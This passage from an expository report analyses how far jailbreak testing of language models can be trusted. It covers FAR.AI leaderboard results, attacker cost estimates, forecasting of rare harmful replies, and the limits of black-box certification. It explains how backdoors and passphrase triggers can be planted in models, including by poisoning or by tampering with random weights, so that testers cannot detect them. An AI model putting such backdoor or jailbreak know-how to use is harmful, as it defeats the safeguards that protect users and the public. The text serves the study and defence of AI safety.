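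- **An unchanged system.** Hosted models can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026.
- **A reliable success check.** If the check misses a share m of real successes, the limit rises to 3/[n(1 − m)].

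### A thousand random jailbreaks

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard that compares how well leading models resist jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester built another 500 by hand.

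An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable help with at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least half. Attacks that passed had to pass a similar test on 24 more requests before the researchers tried them on the full set of 72.

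| Universal jailbreaks found | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Among 500 hand-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the chance that a random attack is a universal jailbreak. The next figure is calculated from that limit and is not a finding of the study. If the true rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 random attacks would include at least one universal jailbreak with probability 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%. The test therefore cannot rule out that either model would probably fail if FAR.AI repeated it with new random attacks.

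The true rate may also be far lower, or zero. If someone initially considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then after seeing 1,000 failures they would put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%.

The rule does not apply to the 500 hand-built attacks, because they are not a random sample. Putting 500 into the formula gives 0.6%, but that figure would describe at most the kinds of attacks this one tester tends to write.

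Another language model scored each reply to check whether the attack had succeeded. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, this judge marked 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If that miss rate applied equally to every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. The judge probably misses fewer of the clear answers that a strong jailbreak produces, since 385 hand-built attacks reached the threshold on Grok 4.5. Its miss rate on more robust models is unknown, because the human labellers found no real successes in the 200 replies they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

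The comparison between models is more solid than the 0.3% limit, because the models faced the same attacks and the same judge. The 95% interval for random attacks runs from about 5% to 8% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.1% to 2.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between these two, or between them and the models that had no failures. In the first round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level and the others at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference worked against the two models with no failures. The results give no reason to rank either of those two above the other.

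Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on some newer models. In its tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates count single harmful answers, whereas FAR.AI counts jailbreaks that work across a domain, so the results do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds these public tests itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

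### What "above $14,200" measures

FAR.AI also estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), contrasts $58 for Grok 4.5 with more than $14,000 for the two models in which testing found no universal jailbreak. These figures are calculated differently. The $58 is the amount spent on testing Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, an average that can't be calculated for a model with none.

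The other figure, $14,200 before rounding, comes from a model of an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. He takes random attacks one at a time and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half work, he continues to 103 requests, enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. He stops at the first attack that passes. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicate attacks, his expected cost is

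cost per request × average requests per attack × (attacks in the pool ÷ expected successes in the pool).

With no successes, the last step would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues divide by 3 instead, following the rule of three. The $14,200 is therefore a third of the cost of running the whole pool once. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks and all had failed, the figure would have doubled with no change to the model. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain without a success, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

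The method matters a great deal to the size of the gap:

| Estimate | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per universal jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | none found |
| Attacker who tries 8 requests first (median of five domains) | $164 | $393 | above $14,200 |
| Attacker who runs the full test on every attack (median) | $925 | $3,300 | above $14,200 |

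The announcement's gap of over a hundredfold comes from comparing the first row for Grok with the second row for the models that withstood the attack. Within the second row, the gap is at least 87-fold for Grok and 36-fold for Gemini, and within the third it is at least 15-fold and 4-fold. The ranking is the same in each comparison and under every change of settings that Timm and colleagues tried.

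They write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong because the formula gives an average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. At the highest success rate the test leaves plausible, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of succeeding within the first $4,300 of spending.

The estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the cost of building one. They also include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works across a domain, a step that someone who wants a single answer can skip. FAR.AI treats the dollar figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price.

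Expert time is another measure of how hard an attack is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the time to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though the institute had still broken every system it tested. Those models are older than the ones on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but the results show that an attack can come to take much longer and still succeed.

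### A minimum standard and a repaired weakness

FAR.AI published its leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The defences needed to meet it are publicly described, and more than one developer already uses them, so a model that fails is behind current practice. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the list, and passing will mean less if developers train on the listed attacks.

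Failed attacks can also show that a developer has fixed a known weakness. Ten of the 500 hand-built attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. This is good evidence that those ten attacks no longer work reliably for biology. However, an attack that still works on 70% of biology requests would count as a failure, and a reworded version might do better. In the other four domains, the newer model had as many universal jailbreaks or more.

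### Why the limit belongs to one generator

The success rate of a random attack depends on how often the generator produces each attack:

p = Σ G(x) f(x), summed over all attacks x,

where G(x) is the probability that the generator produces x and f(x) is the probability that x works. A thousand failures limit this sum for one G. They do not limit f(x) for any particular attack that G rarely produces.

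Suppose that 100,000 of FAR.AI's 100 million combinations work on some model. A random draw then succeeds 0.1% of the time, and 1,000 draws have a 37% chance of all failing. Suppose also that the working combinations all use the same basic strategy, one of 23 in the toolkit, and all include an extra technique that the program adds half the time. Against the same model and with the same toolkit, an attacker who always uses both raises the success rate 46-fold, to 4.6%, and has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

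Hand-picking techniques also raised the share of universal jailbreaks on the two weaker models, from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester had not tailored the attacks to either model.

The tester may only have made better use of weaknesses that random search had already found. Timm and colleagues give evidence for this. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of random and hand-built attacks have a rank correlation of 0.93. But the correlation comes entirely from models on which random search found something, so it doesn't show that skilled attackers would also fail where random search finds nothing. For the two models that held, the only evidence about skilled attackers is that one person's 500 attacks failed.

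FAR.AI also left out every attack that learns from the target's replies, because running these searches across the whole test would have taken too many resources. Timm and colleagues say such searches can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The 0.3% limit therefore doesn't apply to the attackers whom Nasr and colleagues simulated.

### Success over repeated attempts

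An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The success rate for chemical weapons requests on GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% per attempt. At that rate, 50 attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success, and 200 would give a 94% chance. These figures are only illustrations, because 1.4% is an average over many attacks and requests, and the formula requires the rate for the specific attack and request.

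When some requests are harder than others, using the average success rate in the formula overstates how many requests an attacker will eventually get answered. The table compares two invented models, each with an average rate of about 1%. On the first, every request succeeds 1% of the time. On the second, one in ten requests succeeds 10% of the time and the rest succeed 0.01% of the time.

| Attempts per request | Share answered, equal difficulty | Share answered, unequal difficulty |
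|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 18.6% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 66.9% |

On the second model, nearly all the easy requests are answered by the hundredth attempt. Most of the hard requests would eventually be answered too, but a tester who stopped after a hundred attempts might think the curve had levelled off near 11%.

A success rate measured at only one number of attempts is not enough to distinguish these cases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The 2.3% could mean that each attack has a 0.16% chance of succeeding in every scenario, in which case 1,000 attacks would compromise 79% of scenarios. It could also mean that 2.3% of scenarios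 are easy to compromise and the rest are impossible, in which case 1,000 attacks would still compromise only 2.3%.

Attackers differ as well. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance of success, 94% of participants would have succeeded at least once within 100 messages. Only 26% did so, although the average participant sent more than 1,200. Some people may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill probably explain part of the gap.

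Researchers can sometimes predict how an attack's success will grow with repeated attempts. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hughes, Price and colleagues that the share of a benchmark's requests that jailbreak a model grows predictably with the number of attempts.

### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

The rule of three treats all failed attempts alike, though some come much closer to success than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none occurred. Because replies are partly random, even a query that a model refuses has some probability, perhaps one in a million, of getting a harmful answer. The paper measures this probability for each query. When the harmful answer is a specific sentence, the probability can be calculated directly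 from those the model assigns to each word.

They then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions ln(−ln Q(n)) falls in a straight line as ln n rises. Every tenfold increase in n then divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

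For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of getting the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.67 for one query in 10,000, and once more gives 1.78 for one in 100,000:

| One query in | Has at least this chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
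| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried the method on 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

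The direction of an error matters because a developer who underestimates the risk may release an unsafe model. The main method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. When no query in the test had exceeded a chosen danger level, the main method's forecasts of how many would do so were off by an average factor of about six or seven, compared with 2,000 or more for the simpler method.

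Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a user sends each query once. With success rates p₁ to pₙ, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which is the repeated-attempt formula without the assumption of equal rates. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to work. Starting from 1,000 queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average.

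Most of these tests looked for one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or more full replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. But a reply that contains the keyword may not give useful instructions.

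The largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries. Services that handle billions of queries would need a longer extrapolation, and ten data points are too few to support one well. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who do not adapt, and they leave open how accurate the forecasts would be when real attackers change their queries in response to the model. Searching directly for harmful queries avoids that assumption, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

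## Why no number of test queries proves the worst case

The rule of three applies when a tester draws attacks at random. A tester who chooses each query based on earlier replies can do much better, as with the toy filter. But a model can have a weakness that no choice of queries is likely to reveal.

### Two models that testing cannot tell apart

Take a model that never misbehaves, and build a second one that gives the same replies except on a hidden set of inputs. To define the set, treat every input as a whole number x below some very large prime number q. Draw two secret numbers a and b at random from 0 to q − 1 and compute

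h(x) = [(ax + b) mod q] / q,

where "mod q" means the remainder after division by q. The second model misbehaves whenever h(x) is below ε. Because b is random, h(x) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each input has probability ε of belonging to the hidden set.

A tester may now send m queries, choosing each one after seeing the replies to all the earlier ones. The chance that any of them lands in the hidden set is at most mε:

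1. Run the tester against the safe model. It sends some list of m inputs.
2. Run it against the unsafe model with the same random choices. Until a query lands in the hidden set, every reply is the same as before, so the tester sends the same inputs. It can reach the hidden set only if the list from the first step contains a member of it.
3. That list does not depend on a or b, so each input on it has probability ε of belonging to the hidden set. The chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of these probabilities, mε.

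With a million queries and an ε of one in a billion, the chance of finding a failure is at most 0.1%. Random tests give almost the same figure, but this limit applies to every testing strategy, even with unlimited computing power and a full set of scores in each reply. A tester who approves the safe model 95% of the time will therefore approve the unsafe one at least 94.9% of the time, even though the worst failure is 0 for the safe model and 1 for the unsafe one.

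Random sampling needs about 3 billion queries to have a 95% chance of finding the weakness, and even the best method needs at least 950 million. Adding more queries can't rule out a weakness, because for any number of queries m there is a hidden set with ε = 1/(1,000m), which again leaves the tester a 0.1% chance of finding it. Only testing every possible prompt would be conclusive, and there are far too many to try.

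### What the hidden set does to estimates of risk

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint from February, proves the same bound and works out how far a tester's estimate of risk can be from the truth. Let δ be the share of inputs in deployment that belong to the hidden set, and let L be the extra harm that each one does, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive tester samples inputs from a test collection in which hidden inputs have a share of ε. For at least one of the two models, the tester's average error is at least

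(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If a tenth of deployment inputs trigger the weakness, L is 1, and m and ε are as before, the error is at least 2.5 percentage points. This case doesn't require a secret, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that developers test almost entirely on dry roads and then sell to someone who lives where it snows.

An adaptive tester could simply go and test in the snow, so the bound for adaptive testers relies on a randomly placed hidden set. It is much smaller:

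(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this is about a quarter of a billionth. If users choose their inputs without knowing the secret numbers, then on average a share ε of those inputs will land in the hidden set. The adaptive tester may therefore miss the weakness and still estimate the average harm almost perfectly. A large gap between testing and deployment arises only if someone in deployment has information that the tester lacks.

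Srivastava built these models to be hard to test, and states that the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models have such weaknesses. The preprint has one author, and a proof about inspecting a model's internals contains calculations that Srivastava abandons partway. The hidden-set bound does not depend on that proof. Srivastava derives the bound using a formula with one secret coefficient per query, which keeps each new query's chance of hitting the hidden set at ε regardless of earlier replies. A shorter formula with two secret numbers would be enough, because the bound only requires the first hit to be unlikely.

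### Who could find what the tester missed

A weakness that testers are unlikely to find can still be dangerous, because many attackers are in a better position than the testers. The same proof does apply to an attacker with no inside knowledge, who also has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching the hidden set with a million queries.

A dishonest employee could train a language model to answer any request that begins with a secret ten-word passphrase. The employee would then need only one query to exploit this weakness. Nobody else is likely to guess the passphrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 possibilities.

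Attackers may also have better access than testers or send more queries. Anyone who obtains the model's parameters can read a and b and solve the formula for an x that triggers the weakness. A tester who saw only the model's replies would not have warned of this. Even without the parameters, the users of a popular service may together send a billion queries. If each query independently has a one-in-a-billion chance (ε) of landing in the hidden set, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

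The most common case is probably a weakness with some structure. The bound of mε depends on the hidden set being equally likely to be anywhere, but real failures tend to share a cause that a new method can exploit. Thermometer encoding, for example, looked robust until other researchers found a way around its useless gradient. Structure also makes a weakness easier to use once someone has found it. If every input in the hidden set contains the same phrase, the first person to discover one can share the phrase with everyone else.

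The objection therefore holds only if the weakness is scattered and nobody planted it, the model's parameters stay secret, and the total number of queries stays far below 1/ε. A clean test record does not show that a model meets these conditions, since a model with a planted passphrase would have the same record.

### Backdoors that only a key holder can use

A backdoor is a weakness that someone plants on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to sell customers a way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

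It can do this with a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The secret key produces a signature for any message, and the public key lets anyone check a signature but not create one. The firm adds three steps to an ordinary classifier:

1. Split each application into a message and some spare digits that barely affect the decision.
2. Use the public key to check whether the spare digits are a valid signature of the message.
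3. If they are, return whatever answer the firm wants. Otherwise, return the ordinary classifier's answer.

Without the secret key, no efficient program can find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing other customers' signed applications doesn't help anyone sign a new one. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient program can reliably invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, although much of cryptography depends on them.

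The guarantee holds even for a tester who has the classifier's complete code. This makes the backdoor stronger than the set defined by h(x), where knowing the parameters reveals the weakness. It is also stronger than Srivastava's construction, which uses a one-way function with a secret shortcut for inverting it, because a tester who can compute that function forward can produce triggers at will. However, a tester who reads the bank's code would notice the signature check, even without being able to activate the backdoor.

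Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to hide a backdoor from someone who inspects every parameter, for a simple kind of network. Its hidden layer computes features of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where the weights g and the offset b are random numbers that training never changes. Training only decides how to combine the features. The dishonest firm draws the weights so that, for one secret vector k, g·k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then reverses the sign of every feature: a feature with g·x + b = 0.1 goes from cos(0.2π) = 0.81 to cos(1.2π) = −0.81. When all the features change sign, so does the classifier's decision.

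To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the firm's weights from properly generated random ones. That is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, which cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. The firm can use exactly the data and training method the bank asked for, because it tampers only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use the backdoor on any application. It is unclear whether such a backdoor would survive in ordinary networks, where training changes the first layer too.

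These backdoors limit what anyone can certify. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a firm delivered a backdoored version that no efficient test could distinguish from an honest one. An efficient checker that approved the honest classifiers and rejected the backdoored ones would be a test that distinguishes them, so it cannot exist. An efficient checker that never approves a vulnerable classifier must therefore reject almost all the honest ones too. This holds for every training method if the checker has access only to the classifier's replies, but if it also has access to the parameters, the proof covers only the simple networks with random features.

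The bank can avoid the problem by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding proof that the firm ran the agreed training. It could also average the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each application, which removes a backdoor that needs changes much smaller than the noise. But a firm that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

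Attackers who can only contribute training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor by adding examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. If the secret rule for triggers enters training only through the labels on these examples, a model that acquires the backdoor has learned the rule from them. A defender with access to the model's parameters and as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor.

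Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they received more examples. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's result does not cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used in training. Kaneko also leaves open how a defender would get examples of the trigger. A ten-word passphrase is easy to learn from examples, but a tester without any has 10^47 possibilities to search.

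### A minimum number of queries as a guarantee

The hidden-set proof applies to attackers as well as testers, so it is also a security proof. It shows that adv(K, q, t) is at most qε for any attacker who sees only replies and doesn't know the secret numbers. If a developer could similarly prove that every attacker needs some minimum number of queries to break a useful system, limiting each attacker to fewer queries would protect it.

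In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) look for the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training data or the random choices made in training. He asks yes-or-no questions about how the classifier labels particular inputs, then commits to a plan for changing every input within a set distance. He succeeds if the plan does at least half the damage possible with full knowledge of the classifier.

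Their lower bound follows from counting. After q yes-or-no replies, the attacker has seen one of at most 2^q patterns, so he can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Suppose no single plan succeeds against more than a share p of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then all his plans together cover at most a share 2^q × p. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, he needs

q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ) / p].

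If no plan works against more than one in a million possible classifiers, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The harder it is to predict the decision boundary from the training method, the more queries the attacker needs. But this minimum grows slowly as the fraction of classifiers shrinks. The argument guarantees a minimum of 1,000 queries only if no plan works against more than about one in 10^301 possible classifiers.

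An attacker can need many queries to defeat a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke study a task in which the two classes lie on two parallel line segments. The boundary between them is irregular because it depends on where nearby training examples fall, and knowing its shape in one place gives an attacker almost no information about its shape far away. An attacker who wants to do more than a certain share of the possible damage therefore needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the developer instead separates the segments with a single straight line, the attacker can locate it with two binary searches, regardless of the amount of training data.

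They also study networks that separate two spheres, one inside the other, in d dimensions. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect about d² queries to be enough for an attack. They prove that an attack needs a number of queries at least proportional to d, but only for a simplified model of the network's errors.

Greater accuracy can also raise the minimum number of queries, although not by much. Suppose an attacker with full knowledge could fool a classifier on half of all inputs, and that the chance, over possible training sets, of the classifier getting any given input in reach wrong is at most one in a million. Głuch and Urbanke show that the attacker then needs at least 18 queries. Making errors a thousand times rarer adds only about ten more. Głuch and Urbanke also give a general defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier.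 But to guarantee around k queries, it can cover only changes smaller than about 1/(k√d) of the distance between the classes, where d is the number of values in an input. For 100 queries and a picture of 268,203 values, that is roughly one part in 50,000.

All these guarantees concern an attacker who must finish querying before committing to a plan for every input. Many real attackers want to change the model's output for one input and can concentrate their queries on it. Against the nearest-neighbour classifier, such an attacker may need only a few queries near the target, because only nearby training examples affect the decision boundary there.

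### When queries can certify a classifier

An outside tester may not need to find a classifier's exact boundary to show that it is robust. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) ask when someone who sees only labels can estimate the share of inputs on which an attacker could cause an error. They call a class of classifiers certifiable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, a fixed number of queries is enough whichever member of the class the developer supplies.

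Suppose each input is a point on a plane, and the tester knows that the classifier divides the plane with a straight line. The attacker may move a point as long as the horizontal and vertical changes add up to no more than 1, so he can reach anywhere in a diamond around it. The tester queries the point and the diamond's four corners. If the line passes through the diamond, at least one corner lies on the opposite side from the centre and gets a different label. So if all five labels agree, no permitted change can alter the label. By a standard sampling bound, 738 random inputs, at five queries each (3,690 in total), would be enough to estimate the share of inputs that are vulnerable to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

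Now suppose the attacker can move the point up to a distance of 1 in any direction, so he can reach anywhere in a circle. A circle has no corners, and the line might cut off a thin sliver between any two places the tester has checked. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no finite number of queries is enough for a tester who makes no random choices. They leave the case of testers who make random choices for later work.

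The difficulty disappears if the tester accepts a small margin of uncertainty. Suppose the tester must raise an alarm if the line comes within 1 of the point, must not if it stays more than 1.01 away, and may do either in between. The corners of a 23-sided polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1.01 around the point are then enough. A margin a hundred times smaller takes about ten times as many corners.

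A margin doesn't help with every class of classifiers. It doesn't help, for example, with the class whose members give one label to a single hidden point and the other label to everything else. By the usual measure of complexity, this class is at least as simple as the straight lines. But whatever finite list of points the tester checks, the hidden point could be somewhere else inside the circle or well outside it, and the tester can't tell which.

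Checking the diamond's corners is also an attack, since any corner with a different label is an adversarial example. A failed attack can therefore prove robustness, but only if someone has shown that the attack finds every vulnerable input for every classifier in the class. Showing this requires knowing in advance what the classifier can be like. A language model large enough to recognize a ten-word passphrase belongs to a class that includes classifiers with hidden points, so its replies alone cannot certify that it is robust. Its developer would first have to rule out hidden points by other means.

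No useful minimum number of queries is known for attacks on any deployed language model either. Applying the counting bound requires knowing how often a single plan works across all the models that training could have produced, and nobody can describe that range of models well enough to calculate this. Available evidence suggests attacks often carry over from one model to another, as the pages built against SnapGuard did. If one plan defeats even half of the possible models, the counting bound guarantees only that an attacker needs at least one query.

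Existing attacks put an upper limit on the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. The searches that Nasr and colleagues ran often succeeded within a few dozen queries.

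## What a proof of robustness covers

Cryptographers can't test every attack either. Instead, they prove that anyone who broke a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve. A simple case is a system for recognizing forged messages. Two servers share a secret key k and attach a 128-bit tag F(k, m) to each message m. A proof that attackers cannot forge tags has three parts:

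1. Define the game. A program draws k at random. The attacker asks for the tags of messages he chooses, picking each one after seeing the earlier tags. He wins if he then produces the correct tag for a message he has not asked about.
2. Bound the attacker. He may make at most q queries and compute for at most time t.
3. Reduce a successful attack to a hard problem. Here the problem is to tell F, with an unknown key, from a function that gives every message an independent random tag.

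The reduction uses the attacker as a component. Suppose he wins with probability w. A second program receives a mystery function, either F or the random one, and uses it to answer the attacker's queries. If his final tag is correct, the program guesses that the function is F. When the function really is F, this happens with probability w. When it is random, the tag of a new message is a fresh random number, which the attacker can guess only with probability 2^−128. The program therefore guesses F more often in one case than in the other, by w − 2^−128. If no program with about these resources can achieve a gap larger than ε, then

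w ≤ ε + 2^−128.

The proof covers query-adaptive attackers who know everything about the design except the key. But nobody has proved that ε is small. Cryptographers' confidence that ε is small also comes from failed attacks, made by many people over many years on a few standard functions. Because this effort went into a few precisely stated problems, it benefits every system whose security reduces to one of them.

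### What is missing for a model that must refuse

A developer could write down much of the same game for a language model, but the winning condition would be hard to define. No program can identify harmful replies without error, the way a short program can check a forged tag. A judge like the one in FAR.AI's tests misses many successful attacks, so a proof about the replies it flags would leave out many harmful ones. Whether a reply does harm can also depend on facts outside the conversation, such as what the user has already learned from another model. The game would also need a condition on usefulness, because otherwise a model that refuses every request would never lose.

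The designers of the tag system built it from F, so anyone who forges a tag has found a weakness in F. Refusal training has no known reduction of this kind. It adjusts a model's parameters until the model refuses most harmful requests, and nobody has shown that a prompt that gets past these refusals would help to solve a hard problem. A developer who assumes that no efficient attacker can find a jailbreak is assuming the claim to be proved, and similar assumptions about the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked mostly turned out to be false.

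### Pushing a box of inputs through a network

Certificates for classifiers guarantee that the label stays the same for every input in a stated set, a property that a program can check. The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill or computing time, so it doesn't rely on a problem being computationally hard.

Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, one layer at a time. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, two neurons and one output:

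n₁ = max(0, a + b), n₂ = max(0, a − b), z = n₁ − n₂ − 0.45.

A positive z means that the network gives the correct label. The image has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and the attacker may change each value by up to ε. The range of a + b is centred on 0.9 and extends by 2ε in each direction, because ε is multiplied by the sizes of the two weights, 1 and 1. The range of a − b is centred on 0.1 and is equally wide. Negative values then become zero. The lowest possible z comes from subtracting the highest n₂ from the lowest n₁:

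| Quantity | At the image | Range for ε = 0.05 | Range for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| n₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| z | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.65 |

For ε = 0.05, z cannot fall below 0.15, so every permitted image keeps its label. For ε = 0.1, the method cannot certify the image, although no permitted change brings z below 0.15. The method's lower bound on z is too low because it combines the value of n₁ at a = 0.4 with the value of n₂ at a = 0.6, and no image has both values.

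Splitting the box removes some of this error. The lower limit on z is 0.05 both when a is between 0.4 and 0.5 and when it is between 0.5 and 0.6, so the two halves together certify the image. Enough splitting would settle any case exactly, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore combine selective splitting with convex relaxation, which bounds the neurons with linear inequalities. According to *Position* (2025), this typically gives tighter bounds than plain intervals.

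### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Ordinary adversarial training gives networks that are hard to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a second network of the same design. The second network learned to imitate the teacher's answers under attack while keeping its own interval bounds tight. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10:

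| Permitted change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Certified network | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Certified network | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

An attack gives an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower limit. For the certified network at 8/255, the true figure is between 35.84% and 36.69%, so no future attack within the permitted changes can lower its measured accuracy by more than 0.85 points. For the teacher, the limits are about 0% and 41.99%. The teacher may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it. The "about 0%" is a rough figure, because it is based on the verifier failing on the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ten failures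 in a random sample would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

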